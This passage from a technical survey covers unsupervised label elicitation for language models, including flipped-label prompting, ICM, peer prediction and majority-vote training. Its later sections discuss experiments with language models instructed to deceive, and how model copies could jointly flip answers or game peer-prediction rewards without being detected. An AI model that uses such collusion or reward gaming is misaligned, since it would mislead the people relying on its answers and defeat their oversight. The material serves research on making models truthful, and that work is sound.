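Researchers have tested this by giving models prompts in which every example has the opposite label, such as "negative" for a favorable film review. They then compared the models' answers to new questions with the gold labels. A model that ignores the examples keeps its usual accuracy, while one that follows them scores well below 50%.

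In *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*, Jerry Wei, Jason Wei and colleagues (2023) prompted models with 16 examples of each label. The accuracy of OpenAI's text-davinci-002 fell from 90.3% with correct labels to 22.5% with flipped ones. Google's PaLM models fell to as low as 31%, but the original GPT-3 models fell only to chance, and smaller models changed little. Versions of PaLM trained to follow instructions did not fall below chance either, so this training made them more resistant to flipped labels.

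*Why Larger Language Models Do In-context Learning Differently?* (2024) reports the same effect of model size in both pretrained and chat models. A better model may therefore be easier to lead into flipping the labels, although it can also predict the correct labels more accurately.

*Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (Krishna Kumar, 2025) tested eight open models with 1 to 12 billion parameters. The table shows accuracy for three of them on film reviews.

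| Flipped examples | Llama 3.1 8B, pretrained | Llama 3.1 8B, instruction-trained | Gemma 3 4B, instruction-trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 78.5% | 86.6% | 87.0% |
| 2 | 83.4% | 76.4% | 87.9% |
| 4 | 66.4% | 68.6% | 84.8% |
| 8 | 37.4% | 47.4% | 81.6% |

Krishna Kumar concludes that small models cannot learn flipped labels, mainly because a measure called the semantic override rate was zero in every test. But this measure would be zero for any model, because it counts answers that match both the gold label and its opposite, which is impossible. In the accuracy results, however, the pretrained Llama model gave the flipped answer 63% of the time with eight flipped examples, and the trend gives no sign that eight is the limit. Wen and colleagues used the same model for GSM8K, and ICM's prompts can contain many more examples.

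*Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) also found that a model would adopt flipped sentiment labels for financial news, but the model needed substantially more examples to do this than to adopt a persona.

Flipped labels may remain less predictable than the usual ones even with many examples. *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning* (2023) tested larger models, such as Llama 2 70B, with as many examples as their prompts could hold. The models followed flipped labels much better than chance, but their predictions remained much less certain than with the usual labels, and adding more examples eventually stopped narrowing the gap.

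In the idealized calculation, the natural labeling loses its advantage in ICM's score because each prediction becomes equally confident under both labelings. If a real model instead kept an average advantage of only 0.1 bits per label, the total over a thousand labels would be 100 bits, and the finished score could strongly favor the natural labels. However, the tests used familiar tasks such as judging sentiment, and the advantage may be much smaller for a concept that the model barely associates with the words "true" and "false".

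Fine-tuning probably weakens the protection. *Fine-Tuned In-Context Learners for Efficient Adaptation* (2025) used a task in which a model decides whether a list of steps leads back to the starting point. When the answers "Yes" and "No" were swapped, prompting alone taught the new labels very poorly, but fine-tuning worked much better. ICM ends with fine-tuning, so a model trained on a flipped set would probably learn the flip. The faster version also uses fine-tuning to relabel the data, so its protection against a flip depends mostly on its starting labels, which the pretrained model produces without examples.

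### Coherence as description length

*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (Qiu, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) offers a theory of why methods like ICM work. It defines the coherence of a set of answers as the logarithm of its joint probability, with each answer predicted from the earlier ones. An efficient code needs log₂(1/p) bits to describe something with probability p, so the most coherent set of answers is also the one with the shortest description.

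Their example concerns which sauces someone uses for burgers and fries. Suppose mayonnaise for both has a joint probability of 0.3, while mustard for burgers and ketchup for fries has 0.175. Describing these pairs of answers takes 1.74 and 2.51 bits respectively, so mayonnaise for both is more coherent. Yet if each question is considered separately, mustard is likelier than mayonnaise for burgers (0.35 against 0.3), and ketchup is likelier for fries by the same margin. The most coherent set of answers can therefore exclude the most likely answer to each separate question.

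ICM's leave-one-out sum differs slightly from coherence. Qiu and colleagues argue that the two nearly agree on large datasets, because a few more labels hardly change a prediction. The totals do nearly agree, but the sum can miss a difference in coherence between a labeling and its flip. For the idealized predictor with 100 labels, the natural labeling takes 15.3 bits to describe and the flipped one takes 19.5, while the leave-one-out sum corresponds to 15.2 bits for both.

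#### The theorem

The theory assumes that there are N correct labels for some of the questions and that the rest have none. A method then looks for answers that fit these labels and also have a short description. Qiu and colleagues first show that, with probability 1 − δ, a set of answers has an accuracy on all questions within

√((2L + log₂ e + log₂(1/δ)) / 2N)

of its accuracy on the labeled ones, where L is its description length in bits. With 1,000 labels and δ = 5%, the margin is 11 percentage points for a description of 10 bits and 23 points for one of 50 bits.

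Description lengths depend on the prior, the probabilities assigned to sets of answers in advance. The main theorem gives a lower bound on accuracy, and this bound is highest when the prior is as close as possible to the process that produces the correct answers. Closer here means a lower KL divergence, which is the average number of extra bits needed when a code uses the wrong probabilities. Qiu and colleagues argue that a pretrained model is the best available prior because it has learned from the largest sample of text.

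In this account, pretraining therefore supplies most of the information. The search for coherence elicits it by applying what the model learned about some questions to others.

#### Limits of the theory

Qiu and colleagues point out that having the best lower bound does not make a method the most accurate. Subtracting any amount from a valid lower bound gives another valid bound, and a method could be the best for that weaker bound without working better. The theorem also concerns worst cases, and other methods may do better on typical ones. Qiu and colleagues have not compared coherence with the alternatives in experiments.

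The worst-case condition is demanding because it requires log₂(1/δ) to be much larger than the description length. If a set of answers takes 100 bits to describe, log₂(1/δ) might have to be 1,000, and the bound would then guarantee almost nothing with fewer than about 2,000 correct labels.

A more basic limit for ICM is that the theorem requires some correct labels. Even a few would rule out a flipped labeling, which would contradict nearly all of them. Qiu and colleagues conjecture that optimizing coherence alone can achieve the same result because pretraining has already taken the place of the labels. Their supporting argument relies on two unproved approximations.

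They also discuss whether the method could settle on a consistent falsehood, such as a conspiracy theory. They expect pretraining to make most such falsehoods less coherent than the truth, but leave open whether it always leads to one correct solution. They say the correct answers must be more coherent than an average set drawn from the prior. Otherwise, the method may settle on coherent but false answers.

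#### Experiments on coherence

In one experiment, Qiu and colleagues took a small Llama model's answers to 100 GSM8K problems and repeatedly replaced some of them with new ones based on the rest. Average accuracy rose from 24.9% to 35.6% after 40 rounds. The peak accuracy of individual runs averaged 45.9%, but stopping a run at its peak would require gold labels. In preliminary tests, the answers sometimes collapsed into a narrow set, so the researchers mixed in predictions from the original prompt.

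Making answers more coherent can also give them a style that most of the questions don't call for. In another experiment, Claude 3.5 Haiku answered twelve scientific questions and four emotional ones, again revising its answers in light of the others. The scientific answers gradually took on the style of the emotional ones. After many rounds, the model described photosynthesis as "A sacred invitation to explore the remarkable, infinite creativity of biochemical becoming". Qiu and colleagues say that they chose the clearest of three such tests.

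### Simpler methods

Shrivastava and colleagues tested whether ICM's good results require mutual predictability. They tried simpler methods on the same datasets:

- *Random examples.* The prompt contains a few examples with random labels, which mainly show the model the format of the task. On Alpaca, a single random example brought accuracy within one percentage point of prompts with gold labels. Four examples raised accuracy by about 10 points on GSM8K and 13 on TruthfulQA.
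- *Consistent predictions.* The model labels the data without examples, and a program removes contradictions by favoring the most confident labels. Fine-tuning on the result almost matched gold labels on Alpaca and GSM8K, but not on TruthfulQA.
- *Bootstrapping.* The model labels some data, and these labels become the examples in the next prompt. This helped most on TruthfulQA, where each round brought accuracy closer to that of prompts with gold labels. GSM8K needed at least two rounds for much improvement.

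These methods recovered most of the gain on the standard datasets, although bootstrapping may indirectly increase mutual predictability. The comparison with ICM is inexact because Shrivastava and colleagues had to use the published ICM results, and they found that a trailing space in the original prompts had probably reduced accuracy.

They also had trouble reproducing ICM. With the official code, label accuracy on Alpaca rose to about 75% and then fell to about 46% before the search had labeled all 256 items. On the blog posts, it reached about 65% and then fell to 60%. The original researchers confirmed that the settings were the same, and other groups reported similar problems. The fall on Alpaca does not look like a full flip, which would have turned 75% into 25%. But someone without gold labels would not have known that the labels had become worse than chance, or when to stop the search.

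ICM also requires a lot of computation. Each time it evaluates a label, it recalculates the predictions for all the labeled items, so doubling the dataset roughly quadruples the work. Labeling 256 items with the 70-billion-parameter Llama model took hours on four high-end chips, while bootstrapping labeled 1,000 items in about 40 minutes.

When the training sets were more than ten times as large, gold labels improved accuracy by about 10 percentage points, but most of the simpler methods did not improve, and some fell to between 50% and 55% accuracy. Shrivastava and colleagues conclude that the standard datasets are too easy to show whether a method could bring out knowledge that people lack. Canavan and colleagues later confirmed that such methods do significantly worse on harder datasets.

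### Moral judgments

In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei applied ICM to moral questions with four pretrained models. On 2,024 everyday judgments from the Norm Bank collection, such as whether it is polite to quit a job without notice, ICM's labels were at least 81% accurate with every model. Fine-tuning on these labels worked about as well as fine-tuning on human labels, and slightly better for three of the models.

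Results varied more on ETHICS, a set of short scenarios based on different moral theories. The table shows approximate accuracy with Llama 3.1 8B.

| Type of question | Without examples | ICM |
|---|---|---|
| Commonsense morality | 65% | 86% |
| Duties and justice | 58% | 80% |
| Utilitarianism | 52% | 60% |

With every model, ICM did worst on the utilitarian questions, which ask which of two situations is more pleasant. Alizadeh and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of weighing consequences. The annotators' idea of pleasantness may also be less salient to the models than their idea of wrongdoing.

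In both datasets, the gold labels record what people thought. The ETHICS annotators, for instance, were English speakers in the United States, Canada and Britain, and the dataset's creators removed items on which the annotators disagreed. High accuracy therefore shows that ICM can recover a widely shared opinion, which is what a method that favors salient concepts should do best. It doesn't show what ICM would do where the common opinion is wrong.

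A third test used statements that a particular group has, or should have, a human right, such as "women should have the right to equal pay". The pretrained models failed to affirm 12.0% of these rights, the chat models 9.9%, and ICM 4.1%. Alizadeh and colleagues interpret this as a reduction in social bias. But calling every statement true would have produced no failures, and mutual predictability favors giving every item the same label. A fairer test would include an equal number of false claims about rights.

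## Paying for agreement between reports: peer prediction and shared relabelings

A labeling and its flip can get nearly the same ICM score because the score depends only on how well each label fits the others. Peer prediction has the same problem, but its labels are reports from separate people who choose what to say and want to earn as much as they can.

In the usual setting, two people visit the same restaurant and each forms an opinion about whether it is noisy. Economists call this private opinion a signal. The payment rule uses only the two reports. An honest report states the person's signal, which can be wrong, so even a perfect rule would reveal only what people believe.

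Shnayder and colleagues give an example with two signals, here called "noisy" and "quiet". The table shows the probability of each combination.

| | Second person finds it noisy | Second person finds it quiet |
|---|---|---|
| First person finds it noisy | 0.40 | 0.15 |
| First person finds it quiet | 0.15 | 0.30 |

### Why paying for matches rewards a constant answer

Suppose each person earns 1 if the reports match and 0 otherwise. Two honest people earn 0.70 on average. If both say "noisy" about every restaurant, they always earn 1 and don't need to visit.

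Paying for matches can also discourage people with a minority opinion from reporting it honestly. Suppose two people both find a restaurant noisy 70% of the time and both find it quiet 6% of the time. In the other 24% they disagree, and each is equally likely to be the one who finds it quiet. Someone who finds a restaurant quiet should then expect an honest partner to say "noisy" with probability 0.12/0.18, or two-thirds, so saying "noisy" earns more on average than telling the truth.

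### The Dasgupta-Ghosh rule

In 2013, Anirban Dasgupta and Arpita Ghosh proposed a rule that subtracts the matches people would get anyway:

1. Both people report on restaurant A. The first also reports on B, and the second on C.
2. Each earns 1 if their reports on A match.
3. Each loses 1 if the first person's report on B matches the second person's report on C.

The people don't know which restaurants the rule will use for which step. If both always say "noisy", they gain 1 and lose 1, so they earn nothing. The rule also helps the honest minority. In the second example, when someone finds a restaurant quiet and says so, their report matches an honest partner's report on the same restaurant a third of the time, but matches a report on a different restaurant only 18% of the time.

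The payoff formula of Shnayder and colleagues starts with how much more often two signals occur together than they would by chance:

Δᵢⱼ = P(i, j) − P(i) × P(j)

Here P(i, j) is the probability that the first person has signal i and the second has signal j. Let F(i) be the first person's report after signal i, and G(j) the second person's report after signal j. The expected payment is

E(F, G) = the sum of Δᵢⱼ over all pairs of signals for which F(i) = G(j).

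In the first example, each person finds 55% of restaurants noisy. If both find a restaurant noisy, Δ is 0.40 − 0.55² = 0.0975. It is also 0.0975 if both find it quiet, and −0.0975 if they disagree.

| Behavior | Matches on the same restaurant | Matches on different restaurants | Expected payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both honest | 0.700 | 0.505 | 0.195 |
| Both flipped | 0.700 | 0.505 | 0.195 |
| One honest, one flipped | 0.300 | 0.495 | −0.195 |
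| Both always say "noisy" | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0 |
| One honest, one always says "noisy" | 0.550 | 0.550 | 0 |

The rule removes the reward for constant answers, but it can't distinguish two honest people from two who both say the opposite of what they think.

The same pattern holds when people choose their reports partly at random. Let s be the probability that the first person says "noisy" after finding a restaurant noisy, minus the probability that they say it after finding one quiet. Honesty gives s = 1, a flip gives s = −1, and any report that ignores the signal gives s = 0. If t is the same quantity for the second person, the expected payment is 0.195 × s × t, which doesn't change if both s and t change sign.

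### What the rule guarantees

Shnayder and colleagues use two standards for such rules. A rule is *strongly truthful* if mutual honesty earns more than any other pair of strategies, except that it may tie when both people relabel their signals using the same permutation. A rule is *informed truthful* if no pair of strategies earns more than mutual honesty, and any pair in which at least one person's reports ignore their signals earns strictly less.

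The Dasgupta-Ghosh rule is strongly truthful if the signals are categorical, which means that having one signal makes every other signal less likely for the other person. In terms of the formula, Δᵢᵢ is positive for every signal and Δᵢⱼ is negative for every two different signals. The proof has three steps:

1. When both people are honest, their reports match exactly when their signals match. The payment therefore includes every positive Δ and no negative one, so no strategies can earn more.
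2. If the two people report some signal i differently, the payment loses the positive amount Δᵢᵢ. To earn the maximum, they must use the same strategy.
3. If that strategy gives two different signals i and j the same report, the payment includes the negative amount Δᵢⱼ. The strategy must therefore give every signal its own report.

The strategies that earn the maximum are exactly the shared one-to-one relabelings, including honesty.

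Many real tasks are not categorical. If one student gives an essay a 1 out of 5, another becomes more likely to give it a 1 or a 2. Two graders can then earn more if both report "1" whenever they would have given a 1 or a 2. Shnayder and colleagues examined 325,523 peer assessments on 104 questions from online courses. About a third of the questions with three possible grades were categorical, and none of those with more grades were.

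Their solution, the correlated agreement mechanism, counts two reports as a match if their signals are positively correlated. A 1 then matches a 2, so reporters gain nothing by merging them, and the rule is informed truthful for any set of signals. The designer must know which signals are positively correlated, and knowing this also rules out most relabelings. Suppose each of five grades is positively correlated only with itself and its neighbors. Only two of the 120 relabelings preserve this pattern: the original order and its reversal, with 5 for the worst essay and 1 for the best. If the designer instead estimates the correlations from the reports, all 120 score equally well again.

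Similar labels create another tie. In an image task, "ape" and "monkey" may be positively correlated with each other and have the same correlations with all other labels. The mechanism then scores the two labels identically, so one person can swap them without being paid less, even if everyone else is honest.

These rules also assume that nothing distinguishes the tasks in advance. *Peer Prediction with Heterogeneous Tasks* (Mandal, Leifer and colleagues, 2016) gives an example of three yes/no questions with different patterns of answers. Under a simple version of correlated agreement, honest people lost money on average, while someone who always gave the same answer made a profit. The rule uses matches between answers to different questions to estimate how often people would match by chance on the scored question, and that estimate fails when the questions differ in this way. A set of questions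 for a language model can easily be this varied.

### Why a relabeling keeps its payment

*An Information Theoretic Framework For Designing Information Elicitation Mechanisms That Reward Truth-telling* (Kong and Schoenebeck, 2016) explains these results using mutual information, which measures how much one report reveals about another. In the restaurant example, two honest reports have 0.115 bits of mutual information.

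Their framework pays each person the mutual information between the two reports. If someone changes their signal before reporting it, whether by adding noise, merging labels or following any other rule, the result can't carry more information about the other person's report than the original signal did. This is the data processing inequality, and it means that honest reporting always earns the maximum.

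A one-to-one relabeling also earns the maximum, because it is reversible. Let X be a person's signal, Y the other person's report and π the relabeling. Changing X to π(X) can't increase the mutual information with Y, and changing π(X) back to X can't either, so X and π(X) have the same mutual information with Y. Under the conditions Kong and Schoenebeck set, every strategy that is not a one-to-one relabeling earns strictly less.

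Mutual information is even more tolerant of relabeling than the Dasgupta-Ghosh rule. If only one person flips their answers, that rule pays −0.195, but the mutual information is still 0.115 bits, because someone who always says the opposite is just as informative as an honest person.

Kong (2019), in *Dominantly Truthful Multi-task Peer Prediction with a Constant Number of Tasks*, proposed a practical rule with this property. It needs only four yes/no tasks, while earlier rules of this kind needed infinitely many for an exact guarantee. The rule divides the tasks into two groups and calculates for each group

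(number of tasks where both say yes × number where both say no) − (number where only the first says yes × number where only the second does).

The payment is the product of the two results. If one person flips every answer, both results change sign and the product stays the same. In Kong's illustration, the results are −6 and −4, so the payment is 24. The rule is meant to work for people with opposite tastes, whose honest answers usually disagree.

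Kong also suggests using the payments to rank people, such as students who grade essays, by the quality of their answers. With balanced yes/no questions, a person's quality score is proportional to (2q − 1)², where q is their accuracy. A grader who is right 10% of the time therefore ties with one who is right 90% of the time, and ranks far above one who is right 60% of the time. This ranking is sensible if the user can reverse the first grader's answers, but dangerous if the user takes them literally.

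#### Could a cleverer rule do better?

Kong and Schoenebeck (2016) proved in *Equilibrium Selection in Information Elicitation without Verification via Information Monotonicity* that, without information about how common the signals are and how they relate, no payment rule can always pay more for honest reports than for reports that all use the same relabeling.

Their argument compares a town where 80% of restaurants are noisy with a mirror-image town where all the probabilities for "noisy" and "quiet" are swapped. Honest reports from the first town have the same statistics as flipped reports from the second, so the rule must pay the same for both. It must also pay the same for flipped reports from the first town and honest reports from the second. So if the rule pays more for honesty than for flipping in the first town, it must pay more for flipping in the second.

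A bonus for "noisy" reports could break the tie in the first town, as a bonus for "false" labels can in a labeling task. But the same bonus would favor the flip in the second town.

### Asking people to predict others' answers

The rules so far need several similar tasks. Bayesian truth serum, proposed by Drazen Prelec in 2004, needs only one question. Each person gives their own answer and predicts how many others will give each answer. The rule pays people for accurate predictions and for "surprisingly popular" answers, which are answers that turn out to be more common than people predicted.

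This can reward a knowledgeable minority. Suppose 65% of people believe that the color red makes bulls angry, and they expect 85% of people to agree. The other 35% know that this is a common misconception, so they expect 70% to believe it. The average prediction is about 80% "yes" and 20% "no". Since 35% actually say "no", the correct answer is surprisingly popular, even though most people get the question wrong.

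The table shows what happens when everyone flips only their answers, or their predictions as well.

| Reports | Say "yes" | Predicted "yes" | Say "no" | Predicted "no" | Surprisingly popular |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 65% | 80% | 35% | 20% | "No" |
| Only answers flipped | 35% | 80% | 65% | 20% | "No" |
| Answers and predictions flipped | 35% | 20% | 65% | 80% | "Yes" |

In the second row, the predictions are very inaccurate, so people lose part of their payment. Someone who expects others to flip their answers would earn more by flipping their own predictions too. This leads to the third row, where everyone earns as much as with honest reports, but the method selects the wrong answer.

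The impossibility result in Kong and Schoenebeck's paper on equilibrium selection covers this case because it allows any form of report. The same paper proposes a mechanism that also uses predictions and needs only a small group. In an equilibrium, nobody could gain by changing strategy alone. Among the mechanism's equilibria in which everyone follows the same strategy, honesty earns strictly more than anything except a relabeling. Asking for predictions solves the problem of the honest minority and can rule out many dishonest equilibria, but it doesn't rule out the flip.

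### Does the need for coordination protect honesty?

Like Shnayder and colleagues, Kong and Schoenebeck doubt that people would coordinate on a relabeling, which they call unnatural and risky. It is risky under the Dasgupta-Ghosh rule, because someone who flips their answers while others report honestly loses money.

But with payments based on mutual information, or with Kong's rule, one person can flip their answers alone without being paid less.

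Even under the Dasgupta-Ghosh rule, a person loses money by departing from the convention that most of the group uses. If everyone flips, the first person to become honest earns −0.195 instead of 0.195. More generally, if a share f of the group flips and the rest are honest, an honest person expects to earn 0.195 × (1 − 2f) with a random partner, and a person who flips expects the same amount with the opposite sign. Honesty therefore pays better only if fewer than half of the group flip.

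Copies of a language model may start on the same side of this threshold without communicating. Suppose two copies answer yes/no questions on some topic, half of which have the answer "yes". If each copy is right with probability q, independently of the other, they give the same answer to a question with probability q² + (1 − q)², and match on different questions half the time. The expected payment is

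q² + (1 − q)² − ½ = ½(2q − 1)².

| Accuracy on the topic | Expected payment |
|---|---|
| 20% | 0.18 |
| 40% | 0.02 |
| 50% | 0 |
| 60% | 0.02 |
| 80% | 0.18 |

Training that raises this payment moves accuracy further from 50%, on whichever side it started. A model with 60% accuracy on geography and 40% on common misconceptions could become better at geography and worse at misconceptions. Pretraining makes it unlikely that all answers will flip, so a more realistic danger is that answers flip only on topics where the copies share a mistaken belief.

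Identical copies also break the theorems' assumption that a reporter sees only a signal, because each copy sees the whole question. If the copies involve no randomness, they always give the same answer, so they earn 1 − ½ = 0.5 by answering "yes" to half the questions by any rule, such as alphabetical order. Honest copies with 80% accuracy and independent errors earn only 0.18. The payment would therefore be higher for an arbitrary rule applied perfectly than for an honest attempt at a difficult question.

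*Learning and Strongly Truthful Multi-Task Peer Prediction* (Schoenebeck and Yu, 2020) describes related work on such low-effort signals, for example grading an essay by its grammar alone. One partial solution pays only for information beyond the low-effort signal. Shnayder and colleagues cite another proposal, to check some reports at random against known answers.

### What people and learning systems do

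Evidence about which equilibrium people reach mostly concerns constant and other uninformed answers, not relabelings. Shnayder and colleagues describe the experimental literature as divided. They cite a 2014 study by Gao and others as compelling evidence that multiple equilibria matter in practice. In another 2014 study, by Faltings and others, uninformed answers did not appear to be a problem, but participants had many possible answers to choose from, which made it harder for them to settle on the same one. Coordinating on a constant answer or a flip would be easier with only two labels.

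Another approach is to simulate learning with replicator dynamics, a model from evolutionary biology in which strategies become more common if they earn more than average. According to Shnayder and colleagues, an earlier study involving some of the same researchers found that honesty is much more stable under rules that pay more for honesty than for other strategies.

In the restaurant example, if the rule pays for plain matches, an honest person earns 0.70 with an honest partner and 0.55 with a partner who always says "noisy". A person who always says "noisy" earns 0.55 with an honest partner and 1 with a partner who does the same. If more than a quarter of the group always say "noisy", this strategy earns more than honesty and spreads.

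Under the Dasgupta-Ghosh rule, constant answers always earn 0. If 40% of a group are honest, 10% flip and 50% always say "noisy", honest people earn 0.195 × (0.40 − 0.10), or about 0.06, so honesty spreads until it takes over. If 10% are honest and 40% flip, flipping takes over instead. The rule eliminates constant answers, but whether honesty or flipping replaces them depends on the starting proportions.

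Mandal and colleagues tested payment rules in simulations based on user reports from an online map service. The data covered about 20,000 combinations of region, type of business and question. When 80% of the simulated users were honest, the researchers' own rule, which adjusts for differences between questions, rewarded honesty more than always saying "yes", always saying "no", or answering at random. Two rules that use only one task at a time each failed to do this for at least one of these strategies. The researchers did not simulate a group that flips its answers.

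### Peer prediction for language models

In *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, Qiu and colleagues call the models that answer the questions participants and the model that predicts their answers the expert. The score measures how much one participant's answer helps the expert predict another's:

score = log Pr(target's answer | source's answer) − log Pr(target's answer)

The source is the participant whose answer receives the score, and the target is the participant whose answer the expert predicts. If reading the source's answer raises the probability the expert assigns to the target's answer from 2% to 8%, the score is 2 bits. The method adds these scores over all targets and experts. It uses whole written answers with their reasoning, typically 300 to 1,000 words, so it also works where two answers would never match word for word.

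The idea is that a well-informed answer should help predict less informed ones. A correct solution to a difficult problem may also show where others are likely to go wrong, but a wrong answer is little help in finding the right one.

#### What the theorem says

Qiu and colleagues model deception as a function σ that replaces a participant's answer with another. For their first theorem, they assume that the participants and experts have the same beliefs about how likely each combination of answers is. Under this assumption, everyone answering honestly is an equilibrium, and no other equilibrium gives any participant a higher expected payoff.

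The theorem does not establish that honesty is the only such equilibrium. Its proof uses the data processing inequality, which holds with equality when σ is one-to-one. So if all participants flip their answers and the expert knows this, they earn exactly as much as if they were honest. According to the proof, the expert in equilibrium interprets each answer as a transformed one.

A second theorem allows participants and experts to have different beliefs, if there are enough of both and their beliefs come from the same population. Honesty is then an approximate equilibrium, but again not necessarily the only one. Qiu and colleagues say their theorems concern participants who deceive alone, and collusion needs further research.

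#### Training experiment

The participants were four copies of Llama 3.1 8B, one of which was instructed to deceive. The only expert was SmolLM-135M, a model about sixty times smaller. The dataset had 37,079 questions from 85 subjects, rewritten so that every question required a free-form answer.

The researchers first fine-tuned a model on 50,000 deceptive answers, which lowered its accuracy. They then trained it to prefer the answer with the higher peer prediction score in each of 120,000 pairs. This recovered most of the lost accuracy and worked better than training on ratings from a model that judged the answers directly, even when that judge had 7 billion parameters.

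This is an impressive result for such a small expert, but it doesn't test a shared flip. Three of the four participants were honest, so answers were scored mostly against honest ones. The researchers also created the pairs before training, so the answers behind the scores did not change as the model learned. A group of models that continually trained on one another's new answers would be a harder test.

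#### Evaluation experiments

Qiu and colleagues also tested whether the scores could distinguish a model's honest answers from its deceptive ones. The table shows some of the results.

| Expert | Participants | Honest answer scored higher |
|---|---|---|
| SmolLM-360M | Qwen2.5-3B | 80.4% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | Qwen2.5-7B | 80.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | 74.1% |
| Mistral-7B | Mistral-7B | 53.1% |
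| Qwen2.5-3B | Qwen2.5-7B | 44.3% |

Small experts often did best. Direct judging was worse than random guessing against deceptive models 5 to 20 times the judge's size, while peer prediction still worked when the participants were more than 100 times as large as the expert. The researchers explain that a weak expert can't work out the answer alone, so it depends more on the source, which increases the difference between a helpful source and a misleading one.

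But detecting deception is different from detecting errors. The next table shows how the scores correlate with whether individual answers were correct.

| Size of expert or judge | Peer prediction | Direct judging |
|---|---|---|
| 135 million | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| 0.5 billion | 0.19 | −0.02 |
| 3 billion | −0.04 | 0.19 |
| 7 billion | −0.16 | 0.24 |

Qiu and colleagues point out that such correlations are always low when one quantity can only be "correct" or "incorrect". But this can't explain a negative correlation, which means correct answers had lower scores on average. When the researchers compared average scores and accuracy by subject, the correlation was 0.80 for mathematics, 0.02 for the humanities and −0.56 for general knowledge.

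The scores also depended on how many participants were deceptive. With four participants and Mistral-7B as the expert, a single deceptive participant scored worse than the honest ones, but when two or three were deceptive, the deceptive participants scored better than the honest ones. With SmolLM-360M as the expert, the scores became unreliable only when three of the four were deceptive.

These deceptive models were told to write convincing false answers, not to follow a shared relabeling. A free-form question has many wrong answers, so two models that lie separately will often disagree, and their answers then give little help in predicting each other. A yes/no question has only one wrong answer, so this advantage of honesty disappears.

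### Can a fixed expert break the tie?

An expert that reads ordinary English knows what "yes" and "no" mean. It can use that knowledge to break the tie between honest and flipped answers, but not always in favor of the honest ones.

Suppose two honest participants each say "yes" to 80% of the questions in a dataset. Both say "yes" to 72%, both say "no" to 12%, and they disagree on the rest. The expert's prediction for each source answer is correct for honest participants and stays fixed. If the source says "yes", the expert raises the probability of "yes" from 0.8 to 0.9. If the source says "no", the expert raises the probability of "no" from 0.2 to 0.6.

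| Participants | Expert | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Both honest | Expects honest answers | 0.15 bits |
| One flipped | Expects honest answers | −0.70 bits |
| Both flipped | Expects honest answers | 1.00 bits |
| Both flipped | Has learned to expect flipped answers | 0.15 bits |

Participants earn more than six times as much when they both flip their answers as when they both answer honestly. When both say "yes", they gain only log₂(0.9/0.8), or 0.17 bits, because the expert already expected that answer. When both say "no", they gain log₂(0.6/0.2), or 1.58 bits, and this happens on 72% of the questions if they flip, compared with 12% if they are honest. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which requires the expert's probabilities to be right for the strategies the participants actually use.

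The same thing would happen if the expert knew something about each question and expected the correct answer. A wrong answer that both participants agreed on would then be more surprising and could earn more. This may be one reason larger experts' scores correlated negatively with correctness, though the experiments do not distinguish it from other explanations.

Kong and Schoenebeck found a similar weakness in a version of the original peer prediction method, which Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser published in 2005. In the original method, the designer knows how the honest signals relate and uses each person's report to predict another's. Kong and Schoenebeck's version pays each person for how much their report improves that prediction. When people are not honest, the payment no longer equals the mutual information, and honesty may not earn the highest payment. In the first restaurant example,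 with a logarithmic score, people earn 0.115 bits if both are honest and 0.131 bits if both flip their reports.

One remedy is to leave out the subtraction and reward only the probability of the target's answer given the source's, as ICM does with its labels. Correct answers would then score higher if the expert assigns them higher probability. But this also rewards predictable answers, including constant ones, which the subtraction was meant to prevent.

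Schoenebeck and Yu offer a better remedy. Their payments also compare reports on different questions, and the average payment can underestimate mutual information but never overestimate it. One such payment uses r, the probability of the target's answer given the source's answer, divided by its probability without the source's answer. It pays 1 + ln r for answers to the same question and subtracts r for answers to different questions. In the example above, honesty earns 0.11 and the flip earns −0.43. The fixed expert now favors honesty because it knows that honest participants usually say "yes". If they said "yes" half the time and the expert knew nothing about individual questions, honesty and the flip would earn the same.

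This protection lasts only while the expert keeps its original expectations. Qiu and colleagues' method includes a score for training experts to predict accurately, although their experiments did not use it. An expert trained on flipped answers would learn to expect them, as in the last row of the table, and the tie would return. The same is true of Schoenebeck and Yu's rule if it learns its scoring function from the participants' reports.

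An expert can adapt even without training. In Qiu and colleagues' implementation, the expert's prompt contains three earlier questions with both participants' answers, so the expert can learn how the target tends to answer. If the participants flip their answers, these examples are flipped too. Three examples would probably change a small model's expectations only partly, but a larger model with more examples could learn the flip. To keep the expert independent, a designer could leave its weights unchanged and take the examples from a trusted source instead of the participants.

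## Rewarding the majority answer in reinforcement learning

Majority-vote rewards need no separate expert, because the model's own attempts supply both the answers and the label. Zuo and colleagues call their version test-time reinforcement learning (TTRL), because it trains a model on the same questions it has to answer. The most common of 64 answers to a question becomes the label, and attempts that match it earn a reward. Training uses 32 of the attempts, making those with above-average rewards more likely and those with below-average rewards less likely. The updated model generates the answers for the next round of voting, so the labels can change during training.

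### Renaming the answers leaves every reward unchanged

Take the mathematics problem from earlier, whose correct answer is 12, and suppose that 16 attempts end as follows.

| Answer | Attempts | Majority-vote reward | Reward with the gold label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 7 | 1 | 0 |
| 12 (correct) | 5 | 0 | 1 |
| Four other answers | 1 each | 0 | 0 |

The vote gives twelve of the sixteen attempts the wrong reward. Exchanging 12 and 15 in every attempt changes no reward, because the same seven attempts still match the majority answer. The same is true of any one-to-one renaming of the answers. The vote is taken separately for each question, so each question can have its own renaming. For multiple-choice questions with four options, there are 24 possible renamings if the whole dataset shares one, and 24^N if each of N questions has its own.

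So nothing in the rewards favors 12. When the model is trained on one question alone, the outcome depends on its starting probabilities and on chance in the first few votes. Suppose those probabilities match the shares above, and each update multiplies the odds of the rewarded answer by 1.5 without changing the ratios among the others. The table shows what happens if 15 keeps winning the vote.

| Updates | Attempts ending in 15 | Attempts ending in 12 | Chance that 12 leads the next vote of 16 |
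|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 44% | 31% | 23% |
| 1 | 54% | 26% | 7% |
| 2 | 64% | 20% | 1.4% |
| 3 | 72% | 15% | 0.2% |

After ten updates, only about 1% of attempts would end in 12. If 12 had started ahead 7 to 5, the table would be the same with the two answers swapped.

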